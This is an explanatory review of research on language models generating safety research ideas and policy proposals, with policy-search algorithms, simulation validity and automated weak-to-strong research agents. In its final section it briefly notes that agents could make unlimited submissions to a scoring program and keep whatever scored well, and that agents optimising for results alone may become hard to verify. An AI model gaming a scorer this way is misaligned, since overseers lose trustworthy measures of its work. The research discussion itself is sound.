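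Si and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas in 2024, with a model that is now several generations old. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write one idea within ten days, and offered another $1,000 for each of the top five ideas. The model received the same instructions and the same mix of topics. Safety was one of the seven topics and accounted for 5 of the 49 human ideas. Another model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style so that reviewers could not recognise an author by the prose. 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

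The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain either gap. When one of the researchers picked the machine's ideas by hand instead of using an automatic ranking, their overall score rose to 5.34.

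The human writers may not have been at their best. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers' habits matter more for anyone using such scores. Their overall scores closely followed how novel and exciting they found an idea, but were almost unrelated to how feasible they thought it was (a correlation of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match).

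Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, found out what happened when people carried the ideas out. They gave 43 researchers one idea each at random, 19 by people and 24 by the model. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset but had to keep the proposed method. They spent about 103 hours each on the work and wrote it up in a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the results, again without knowing whose idea it was. The mean scores from 1 to 10, before and after, were as follows:

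| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Machine ideas before | Machine ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They also ended lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. The machine ideas in this sample had started slightly above the full set from 2024 (6.0 for expected effectiveness, against about 5.5). Some of their fall may therefore be because their initial scores were high by chance, but that could hardly explain a drop of nearly two points.

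The follow-up shows that reviewers overrated the machine's ideas when they were still on paper, but not that machine ideas are worse than human ones. Scores given before the work only weakly predicted scores given afterwards, and the machine ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Together, Si and colleagues' two studies suggest that a good first impression is a poor reason to fund a proposal, especially if a model wrote it.

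In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead judged proposals by what researchers went on to do. They gave language models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers published in 2026. The fields were machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Research teams rarely have the same idea as one another, so Zhong and colleagues used the rate at which the 2026 papers matched one another as the human baseline. On average, the models' proposals matched the papers at 18% of that rate.

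The models found the right problems far more often than they found the methods people chose to solve them. In one example, the problem was that a model made of many separate components, called experts, runs slowly because it has to keep loading them into memory. The human researchers retrained the part that chooses experts so that it would reuse recently loaded ones. One machine proposal was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which experts it would need next.

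A different method could be better, so Zhong and colleagues also asked eleven reviewers to score 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. The gap in expected success was 26 points for proposals that matched no human paper, compared with 15 for those that did. This is evidence against the hope that a model's strangest ideas are mostly opportunities that people have overlooked.

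The comparison favors the human papers, because people had already worked on the ideas in them and many failed ideas never become papers. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best-rated model, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched human research most often but received the lowest ratings, so a high match rate does not imply high quality.

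Machines do better when a person has already chosen the goal. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, took eight projects that experts had devised. For every project, one expert and three AI assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in versions from mid-2025) each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the machine plans 3.51. The researchers often disagreed with one another and the sample was small, but the scores show no sign that the machines planned worse. Two AI reviewers scored the mach, plans about a point higher than the human ones, so ranking proposals by machine may favor those written by machines.

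The physics study tests planning, not the invention of ideas, because the experts supplied the goals. Nobody carried out the plans, so their ratings might have dropped if someone had, as they did for Si and colleagues' machine ideas. For safety work, the result supports a modest use, where a researcher who already knows what they want to find out asks a model for several ways to do it.

More elaborate systems may produce more novel proposals, though the evidence is slight. Saraogi and colleagues compared five pipelines that build a proposal in several steps. A system that repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft scored 2.17 out of 5 for novelty. Two others scored 4.17. In one, several AI agents played a research team, including a sceptic who objected to derivative ideas. The other read many abstracts and looked for gaps between them. Feasibility varied much less across the pipelines,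 from 2.5 to 3.0.

Only six experts took part, so each score is an average of six ratings, and there were no human proposals for comparison. Some pipelines also ran on different models, so the results can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the model. The low score for self-criticism is still plausible, because refining a familiar idea doesn't make it more original.

### Why the output repeats itself

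In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, only about 200 (5%) of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates. The researchers had tried to prevent duplicates by listing the titles of all earlier ideas in the prompt and telling the model to avoid repeating them. The share of new ideas in each batch still fell until further sampling produced almost nothing new.

A simple calculation shows why more sampling soon stops helping. If a model has N ideas to offer and is equally likely to give any of them, the expected number of different ideas after n samples is

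N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^n)

With N = 200, the first 200 samples would yield about 127 different ideas, and 1,000 samples would yield about 199. The remaining 3,000 would add only one more. Real models produce some ideas much more often than others, so the rare ones take longer to appear, but the curve flattens in the same way. The figure of 200 also depends on the similarity threshold used to define a duplicate.

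The repetition comes from training on human writing. When asked for new ideas about a topic, a model tends to produce the combinations of ideas most common in writing about it. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes this as inheriting the habits of the research community. Asking the model to be original doesn't remove these habits, because it has also learned what people usually write when they are trying to be original.

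Newer models still repeat themselves. In one part of *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues labelled every document by the task it addressed. The 2026 papers on automated research covered 200 tasks, while an equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was free to choose its own subject, covered 36. When they enlarged some sets of proposals to between 4 and 17 times their original size, the match with human research rose slowly and then levelled off far below the human level.

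Repeated proposals waste the reader's time and can make an idea seem more widely supported than it is. If a model suggests the same scheme in 300 of 1,000 proposals, those 300 amount to one opinion repeated, because they all come from the same model. The count is better evidence of how often the scheme appears in the training data than of whether it works.

### Getting more variety

The simplest remedy is to give each run a different starting direction. When Zhong and colleagues assigned a topic to every run, the number of tasks in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals rose from 36 to 125. When later runs could also look up the proposals from earlier ones, it rose to 192, nearly the human figure. When the model instead chose its own direction from a map showing how crowded each area of the field was, the number rose only to 39. It is therefore better to assign unusual directions than to expect the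 model to choose them from a map.

A search for safety proposals could take its directions from a grid. One side would list harms, such as theft of a model's weights or sabotage by an agent, and the other would list who might act, such as an insurer, a chip maker or a court. Ten harms and ten actors make 100 prompts, most of which a person probably wouldn't have thought to write. Some combinations will make no sense, but a reader can dismiss those quickly.

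In *IdeaTaste*, the version with 192 tasks had wider coverage than the version with 36 but matched only slightly more human ideas. Assigning directions therefore helps most to keep a search from missing a whole area, and does much less to improve the quality of what it finds there.

Another remedy is to use several different models. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give the philosophical argument for this. They draw on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group of problem-solvers with different methods can be expected to beat a group of the best individual ones, because its members get stuck in different places. They also give the example of stomach ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed acid, and an influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few people kept working on the bacterial explanation,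 and it proved correct.

The argument is sound if the models get stuck in different places. That is doubtful for models trained on much the same text, and Zhong and colleagues cite several studies that found ideas from different models to be highly similar. A user can easily check this by removing duplicates across two models' output. If most of the second model's ideas disappear, it has added little. It also takes almost no effort to keep at least one proposal of each distinct kind on the list, even if its first scores are poor, and the ulcer story suggests doing so as a precaution.

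Artiles and colleagues take the most deliberate approach, looking for ideas that make sense but that current researchers are unlikely to have. They split 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 recurring building blocks, which they call idea atoms. They represent a new research direction as a set of three atoms, and there are 3,353,896 possible sets.

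They trained one model to estimate the coherence of a set, meaning how plausibly its atoms could appear together in one paper. Another model estimates availability, or how close the set is to the past work of existing authors. It takes the authors whose work is closest to the set and uses the median of their scores, so that one person who has published on everything cannot make an idea count as available. Each set S then gets the score

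F(S) = (1 − β) × z_C(S) + β × z_U(S)

Here z_C is the set's coherence and z_U its unavailability, each measured in standard deviations from the average of all the sets, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to unavailability. Artiles and colleagues used β = 0.7. A set that is one standard deviation above average in coherence and two above in unavailability scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. A very coherent but ordinary set, two above average in coherence and average in unavailability, scores only 0.6. A language model then writes up the best sets as proposals.

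The 300 sets this method chose were more varied than 300 chosen by leading language models, even when those models were given all their earlier choices. Human experts rated the resulting ideas about as highly as those from the strongest alternative. So the method increased variety without an obvious loss of quality, which the simpler remedies have not clearly done.

Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and checked its choices against that year's papers. When it selected less than 1% of the possible sets, it found combinations that appeared in 2025 at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the ones that matter to somebody looking for new ideas, the best figure was 3.24 times chance. This shows that the scores help predict which untried combinations are workable. But a combination counts as a success only if some researcher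 reached it within a year, so the test provides little evidence about ideas that nobody would have reached.

Nobody has yet published such a search for safety policy. It would need a large collection of laws and proposals in place of the papers, and the collection would have to be nearly complete. Otherwise the availability model would label an idea as out of reach just because the collection left out the people who work on it.

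Selecting proposals for quality can also remove some of the variety that the remedies add. When Baig and colleagues cut 20 proposals per question down to 3, they favoured those that resembled existing human proposals, because they judged these to be better. They note that this made the results less novel. When filtering by resemblance to good past work, it therefore makes sense to look through the discarded proposals before deleting them.

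### Whether researchers lack ideas

In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most people who tried to build AI tools for alignment research would fail because they didn't know where the research was stuck. He compared them to founders who want to sell equipment to biologists but have never worked in a lab. He guessed that the lack of lab experience would cut the founders' chance of making something really useful by a factor of ten, even if they interviewed plenty of biologists.

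Wentworth's first example of a useless tool was a language model that produces random ideas, because he thought the field already had plenty of those. He welcomed help with programming but considered it minor, since coding an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be informative took weeks or months. He still thought weak tools could plausibly double research speed. He wanted tools that would keep track of what strong researchers hold in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through a proof. He advised toolmakers to do the research themselves for a while first.

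One critic replied that alignment has no settled approach, so it may need ideas more random than the ones people keep having. Another pointed out that random search is hopeless in a problem with many dimensions, because each added dimension doubles the number of possibilities. Wentworth answered that expertise is mainly knowing the constraints a solution has to meet, and that nearly all random ideas meet none of them. He agreed with the critic that the language models of the time failed to produce even new bad ideas.

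Another participant defended random suggestions as a way to jolt people out of a familiar line of thought while they still do all the real work, but worried that they might also teach people to prefer whatever sounds right. One reader also disputed the factor of ten, putting the penalty for inexperience between 30% and 80%. The reader noted that widely used research tools such as Google Scholar are general products, which suggests that their makers did not need deep knowledge of every field they serve.

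Later results mostly support Wentworth's view of where the difficulty lies. Si and colleagues' 4,000 ideas per topic shrank to 200, and the ones that looked best as written proposals lost their lead when people carried them out. In *IdeaTaste*, the models often identified which problems to work on but seldom found the approaches that people took. This resembles Wentworth's complaint that the slow part is finding the right way to pose a question, and a tool that only generates more ideas doesn't help with that.

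*TASTE* gives some support to his advice about expertise. Its prompts contain criteria that Baig and colleagues extracted from sessions where experienced safety researchers graded proposals together, and the proposals generated with those prompts were often as good as a fellow's. But the study had no version without the criteria, so it's unclear how much of the quality came from them.

The results do not settle his main claim, which was about the hardest conceptual problems, such as defining what an AI system should value when its understanding of the world changes. *TASTE* asked for projects that two people could finish in four months, and the other experiments were even less like those problems. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He suggests automating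 a lot of this research first and using the results to help with the conceptual work.

For a team that wants to use a language model now, the most practical response to Wentworth is to have the researchers who are stuck write the question and its constraints themselves. They know which answers they have tried and can tell within a minute or two whether a proposal misses the point.

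## Searching combinations of policies

A government that wants to reduce a harm from AI will usually adopt several measures at once, and these may reinforce, duplicate or obstruct one another. Once people agree on a list of measures and a way to score combinations of them, a program can search those combinations.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) does this for three harms that generative AI might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The list for political manipulation has 31 measures. Each pairs an actor with an action, such as schools teaching digital literacy or news publishers disclosing any use of AI in their stories. Members of the public came up with the measures in an earlier study, after reading short stories about the harm. Each measure can be included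 or left out, so there are 2^31 possible packages, or about 2.1 billion.

### How a genetic algorithm searches

A genetic algorithm needs every candidate in a form that it can cut up and recombine. Here a package is a string of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the package includes a measure and 0 means that it doesn't. Suppose the list had only six measures:

1. Technology companies disclose how they collect and use data.
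2. News publishers disclose their use of AI.
3. Schools teach digital literacy.
4. News publishers check the facts in every story.
5. Technology companies make their models cite sources.
6. Independent bodies audit AI models.

The string 110001 then stands for a package of both kinds of disclosure plus audits, and 001110 stands for the other three measures.

For political manipulation, Barnett and colleagues started with 201 random strings. The program scores them all and picks pairs of parents at random, giving strings with higher scores a greater chance of being chosen. Weak packages occasionally become parents too, so a useful measure can survive even if it first appears in one of them.

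In 80% of cases the program swaps a stretch of the two parents' strings, and otherwise it copies them unchanged. Swapping the second to fourth digits of 110001 and 001110 gives the offspring 101101 and 010010. The first combines data disclosure, digital literacy, fact-checking and audits, which neither parent did. Each digit of the offspring then has a 3% chance of flipping. This mutation can bring back a measure that has vanished from every string, which swapping cannot do.

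The three best strings also pass unchanged into the next generation, so the search can't lose its best result so far. The cycle repeats until many generations pass without improvement. The final package may not be the best possible one, because the search can settle on a package that beats all similar ones even though a less similar one is better. Two thirds of the final packages Barnett and colleagues found were unique, so a single run gives the misleading impression that there is one answer.

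When cost counted towards the score, they had far fewer than 2.1 billion packages to search, because the program left out nine of the 31 measures that their experts had judged legally or technically impossible. That leaves 2^22 packages, about 4.2 million, and a computer could check them all if scoring were quick. But scoring was slow and expensive, because a language model had to rewrite and rate three stories for every package. This made the genetic algorithm worth using, more than the number of packages did. One run, for one harm and one set of weights, took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

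### What goes into the score

Each package gets the score

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is harm mitigation, C is cost and D is public support (D for "democratic"). The weights α, β and γ set how much each of them counts.

| Component | What it measures | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| M, harm mitigation | The fall in the rated severity and reach of the harm when a story is rewritten as if the package were law | A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which Barnett and colleagues tuned to rate stories as lay people do |
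| C, cost | The burden on whoever has to act, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), added up over the package | Barnett and her three co-authors, who have expertise in policy, law, journalism and AI |
| D, public support | How far people agree with a measure (1 to 7) times the priority they give it (1 to 3), averaged over the package | Lay people recruited online for the earlier study |

M is 65% severity and 35% reach, which the paper calls magnitude. Before combining the components, the program rescales them so that their averages and spreads match across 1,000 random packages. Only M can reflect whether two measures work better together, because C and D come from ratings of single measures.

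A package's cost is the sum of its measures' costs, but its public support is the average of their support. If α is zero, the best package always contains exactly one measure, because cutting a larger package down to its most popular measure lowers the cost without lowering the average support. Barnett and colleagues got one-measure packages when they left out harm mitigation, but this would have happened with any list of measures.

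The cost score covers only the burden on the party that acts. The panel gave the lowest score, 1, to a rule that technology companies limit the use of their models in news and politics. The rule may be a small burden for those companies, but it would also burden newspapers that rely on the models.

A single panel member could also remove a measure by rating it impossible. On the list for political manipulation, a government campaign to raise awareness of the harms of AI got a cost of 1. On the list for sensationalism, a national government campaign about the harms of AI-generated news got a 4, the code for impossible. The campaigns are so similar that the difference probably comes from the raters. Measures that experts rule out before a search are therefore worth rechecking.

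### Choosing the weights

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that two packages have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | M | C | D | F with all weights 1 | F with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 1.8 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7 |
| Set B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.3 |

With equal weights, B scores higher than A, 0.7 to 0.5. With α = 3, A scores higher, 1.7 to 1.3. The order changes when α passes about 1.67, even though the facts about the two packages stay the same. Whether a reduction in harm is worth its cost is a question of values, and someone has to answer it before the program can rank anything. Choosing equal weights also answers it, and is less neutral than it looks because the effect of the weights depends on how the components have been scaled.

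Barnett and colleagues ran the search with seven main sets of weights. Averaged over the three harms, the winning packages were as follows:

| Weights (α, β, γ) | Average number of measures | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Only harm (1, 0, 0) | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Mostly harm (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| No public support (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
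| No cost (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Mostly public support (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Mostly cost (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

The falls are in points on a scale from 1 to 5. Each row is based on only about six runs, so small differences between rows mean little. For instance, severity fell further with extra weight on cost than with equal weights, the opposite of what one would expect.

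The packages differ much more clearly in size. When only harm counted, the search included nearly half of the measures. When cost didn't count, two thirds of the runs also chose at least one measure that the experts considered impossible. One package against sensationalism had 12 measures, four of them impossible, including a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts. Barnett and colleagues recommend that future users exclude such measures from the start instead of relying on the cost term to keep them out.

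Some measures appeared in the final packages under many different weights, which makes them a reasonable place to start a discussion. Data transparency by technology companies was in 69% of the final packages against political manipulation, and disclosure of AI use by publishers was in 50%. But these two measures also had the highest public support, which gave them an advantage in every run that counted public support.

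Which harms are included matters as much as the weights. When Barnett and colleagues searched all the measures against all three harms at once, with equal weights, the search chose only two measures from the unemployment list. Measures that help with only one problem, such as those involving trade unions, did badly when the score was averaged over several. A safety policy aimed at one rare but terrible risk could score badly for the same reason.

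Alternatively, the search can leave out weights and find every package that no other package beats on all counts. This set is called the Pareto frontier, and people can choose from it afterwards. Barnett and colleagues preferred to have users state their weights first, because that makes the users accountable for their priorities. However, a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a third package, C, has M = 0.42, a cost of 0.3 and public support of 0.45. It is cheaper and more popular than A, and it reduces harm more than B. Yet no set of weights would rank it first, because it matches the midpoint between A and B on cost and support but reduces harm slightly less than the midpoint. A committee split between A and B might well agree on C if it knew about it.

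### Perceived harm in rewritten stories

M is the component most likely to mislead readers, because "harm mitigation" sounds like a real-world measurement. Barnett and colleagues state that their data concern perceived harm, not actual harm. A language model wrote the original stories, which are about 340 words each and describe life in the United States in 2029. For each package, o3-mini rewrites a story as if the measures had become law, which means it also determines whether they work, and then rates how bad things are in the new version.

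In one of the unemployment stories, a journalist called Jenna has lost her job to AI. The model rewrote the story on the assumption that publishers had limited their use of AI and strengthened the human element in journalism. In the new version, the newspaper is full of warm, handcrafted writing and Jenna lingers over its pages, but she still doesn't work there. The rating prompt tells the model to focus on events and ignore prose style, but the gentler mood could easily lower the story's severity rating even though Jenna hasn't got her job back.

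The results are also suspicious because packages of only one or two measures lowered severity by 1.28 points, almost three quarters of the 1.76-point fall from packages of about eleven. The best single measure may really account for most of the reduction, or almost any new law may make a rewritten story milder. Anyone who uses this method could check by having the model rewrite the stories with an irrelevant law, such as one about parking fines, and seeing how far the ratings fall.

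Barnett and colleagues put more effort into matching the model's ratings to those of lay people. Six or seven people had already rated each of 234 stories, but they hardly agreed with one another (average reliability of 0.07, where 1 is perfect). So the researchers paid 109 people in the United States to rate 18 stories about the three harms, which gave about 36 ratings per story and much steadier averages.

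They used the larger collection to refine the prompt and the 18 stories to test it. In the prompt, they asked the model to imagine five judges, including a venture capitalist, a worried parent and a professor of communication, and then they chose which judges' scores to combine. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. The model's ratings matched no demographic group noticeably better than another.

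This is fairly good agreement on average opinion, although with 18 stories the true correlation for severity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The correlation is also for ratings of single stories, whereas M depends on the difference between two versions. When Barnett and colleagues repeated the ratings with two Claude models, the scores were lower throughout but the differences were similar, which suggests that the differences don't depend heavily on the choice of model. A search that keeps the highest-scoring packages will still tend to keep some that the model happened to overrate, a selection bias that affects any ranking.

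Even a perfect match would only show that the model can stand in for lay readers. Readers can judge how bad it would be if voters believed faked news, but they have no special knowledge of whether labels would prevent that. For the risks that most concern AI safety researchers, such as sabotage by an advanced model, what seems to help in a story probably differs even more from what would help in reality.

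### Whether models can predict the effects of policies

Testing such simulations properly requires real policies with known outcomes. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) introduces PolicyCast, a dataset for such tests built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. Models receive evidence from before a policy decision and predict whether a bill will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose.

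The best predictor of who would be affected, and how, was a small model that Le and colleagues had trained on earlier cases. It has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a test on 12 broad groups, such as model developers and suppliers of computing power, it scored 0.62 out of 1 for identifying the affected groups and 0.85 for telling gains from losses. Two much larger models given only a prompt, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, scored at least 0.18 lower on the groups and 0.17 lower on gains and losses.

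This supports using a small, specialised model where there are enough past cases to train it, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Automatic methods produced some of the test labels and most of the trained model's examples, so the model may have partly learned how the labels were made. On named organisations, where people had researched every test label, training raised the same small model's score for gains and losses only from 0.61 to 0.69. The larger models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the best models of 2026 might do better with only a prompt.

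Many policy simulations give each interested party its own AI agent and let the agents argue. In PolicyCast, one prompt covering all the groups scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than separate agents at predicting gains and losses, for all three models that Le and colleagues tried. Letting the agents talk for up to 20 rounds did not consistently improve the score, and in one test with targeted messages it lowered the score by 0.09.

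The conversations also mattered less than they appeared to. When one agent proposed a joint action with a full argument, the other adopted it 35.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% when nobody proposed anything. But listing the action as an option, without any argument, led to adoption 40.5% of the time. A user who read the transcripts might have concluded that the argument persuaded the other agent. In a policy search, a staged debate between a simulated regulator and a simulated AI company is therefore probably not worth the extra computation.

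Le and colleagues tested predictions of whether 99 bills would pass, and found that the result depended heavily on where a bill came from. They measured accuracy so that passed and failed bills counted equally. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the United States Congress scored 86%, while a language model given the bill's text scored 80%. Adding a record of earlier events raised the model's score to 89%. A model can sound well informed about a bill's prospects and still predict less accurately than a simple rule, so it makes sense to compare any policy simulator with such a rule first.

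PolicyCast still can't show whether a policy works. Except for whether bills passed, its reference answers are judgements made by researchers or taken by a language model from analysts' articles, not measurements of welfare. It tests whether a model can predict who will gain or lose, but M has to predict how much a harm will shrink.

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's policy choices with those of experts on homelessness, a problem with a far longer policy history than AI. Each scenario in the study describes a dilemma for a charity and offers four policies. Two experts from each of three cities ranked the policies in ten scenarios about their own city, and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, ranked the same policies.

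| City | Model and experts chose the same top policy | The two experts chose the same top policy |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend, Indiana | 50% | 20% |

Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The model agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, or more often. But each city had only ten scenarios, so the 20% for South Bend means two agreements. And because the experts differed so much, agreement with them is weak evidence that the model is right.

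Where the model and the experts disagreed, the model tended to choose policies that protect people from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose policies that build skills and social ties. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, for example, the model chose a monitored car park and an expert chose grants to create rooms they could move into. If a model is used to score packages of policies, a similar bias could affect every score.

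Le Coz and colleagues then tested three of the Barcelona disagreements in an existing computer simulation of the city's homeless people. The model's choices met the simulated people's needs slightly better than the expert's. This result can't independently confirm the model's choices, because it depends on how another language model, DeepSeek-R1, translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behavior.

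*Street-Level AI*, a 2025 study, tested language models on a related task, ranking people by their need for homelessness services. Their rankings had little or even negative correlation with official scoring systems, and the models were poor at predicting who received help.

### Rules tried on real people

A stronger test is to try a machine-designed rule on people and see what happens. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a small-scale experiment of this kind by researchers at DeepMind. Groups of four people played an investment game for money. In each round, players received some coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

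The simplest rule is to divide the fund equally. If all four players have 10 coins and invest everything, the fund grows from 40 coins to 64 and each player gets 16. If one player invests nothing while the others invest everything, that player keeps 10 coins and gets 12 from the fund, for a total of 22. So everyone is tempted to hold coins back, and contributions under this rule did fall from round to round. In most groups, one player also started with more coins than the others, so the fund could lose its largest contribution if a rule took too much from that player.

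Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in pilot games. They then had a learning program design a rule that would win the votes of these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under this rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again. The designed rule won 66% of the votes against equal division and 61% against paying people in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5% against the strongest standard rival, which paid people according to the share of their own coins they put in. Voters had no reliable preference between these two rules where starting wealth was most unequal.

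The winning rule resembled that last rival but gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It also won 62% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote. Koster and colleagues had deliberately given the program no memory, which kept its rule simple enough to describe in words.

The most instructive comparison was with a second machine-designed rule, trained on simulated players who only maximised their own winnings. When players started with unequal wealth, that rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human play. The program had successfully optimised both rules by its own measure, and only the games with real people showed that one simulation had misrepresented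 how people behave.

These votes are a much better guide than ratings of a rewritten story, because the voters had experienced both rules and money depended on the result. But the votes measure only how popular a rule was in a game of about half an hour. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. They present their work as a way to research rules, not as a case for government by AI.

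Later work has improved the method more than it has widened its use. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by an overlapping team, describes HCMD-zero, a version that starts from a random rule and alternates between collecting human votes and improving the rule. After about seven cycles, it found a rule more popular than strong rules designed by people. Repeating the cycle helps address the problem that simulated players learn from people who lived under the old rules, and people may behave differently under a new one.

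Without human players, a program can arrive at policies that few governments would consider, even if they do well by the program's own measure. The review gives the example of the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated economy where simulated workers gathered materials and built houses. It arrived at tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that work in the field is still largely proof of concept.

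Researchers could test some of the measures on Barnett and colleagues' list in a comparable trial with real people. A newspaper could label AI-written stories for a random half of its readers and compare what the two halves believe a week later, and schools could teach digital literacy in randomly chosen classes. Rules for AI developers are harder to test. There are too few leading developers to form a large comparison group, and the harm may be too serious to risk even once. The developers would also know that the trial would shape the final law. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may change their behaviour to influence a rule if they know it will be fitted to that behaviour, and an AI company would have more money at stake than any player in the investment game.

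## Searching for technical safety methods by experiment

A research agent that searches for training methods is a general language model confined to a narrow task. Anthropic has used Claude models this way, giving them a safety problem, a computer for running experiments and a score to improve.

The agent reads about the problem, proposes a training method, writes the code and trains a small model with it. A separate program tests the result and returns a score. The agent then looks for what went wrong, changes the method or drops it, and tries again.

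The score here comes from the behaviour of a model the agent has trained, whereas in a policy search it may come from ratings of invented stories. A method that sounds good but does nothing gets a low score within an hour or two, so the loop suits tasks with a clear measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues warn against automating hard-to-supervise tasks in the same way, because people could miss the agent's mistakes.

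*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early agent of this kind, which gave models extra training to reduce political bias, flattery of the user and one type of jailbreak. Most of the evidence comes from two larger studies that Anthropic released in April and August 2026.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this situation by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one, which gets some of the labels wrong. Ideally, the strong model learns the task without copying the mistakes.

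Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to find better training methods for this problem. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents' score was the **performance gap recovered**, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Here "method" is the student's accuracy after training with the method under test, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.23. At 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

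Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human effort would not have been much cheaper. At $150 an hour, the rate for researchers in the August study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 before any computing. The agents did far better for similar money, but their job was easier in some ways. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones, and they had the researchers' code to start from. They could also make unlimited submissions to the scoring program and keep whatever happened to do well on that particular test.

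One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's own first guess. Suppose the teacher picks reply A on a pair of a kind where it is right 60% of the time, whereas the untrained student gives A only a 30% chance of being the preferred reply. The corrected probability of A is

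(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39

and the label now leans towards B. The student trains on the corrected labels, its new judgements replace its first guesses, and the method goes through the same steps once more.

Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to propose them. This supports the premise that checking is easier than finding, at least for methods that people can still follow. They expect that to change if agents keep optimising for results alone.

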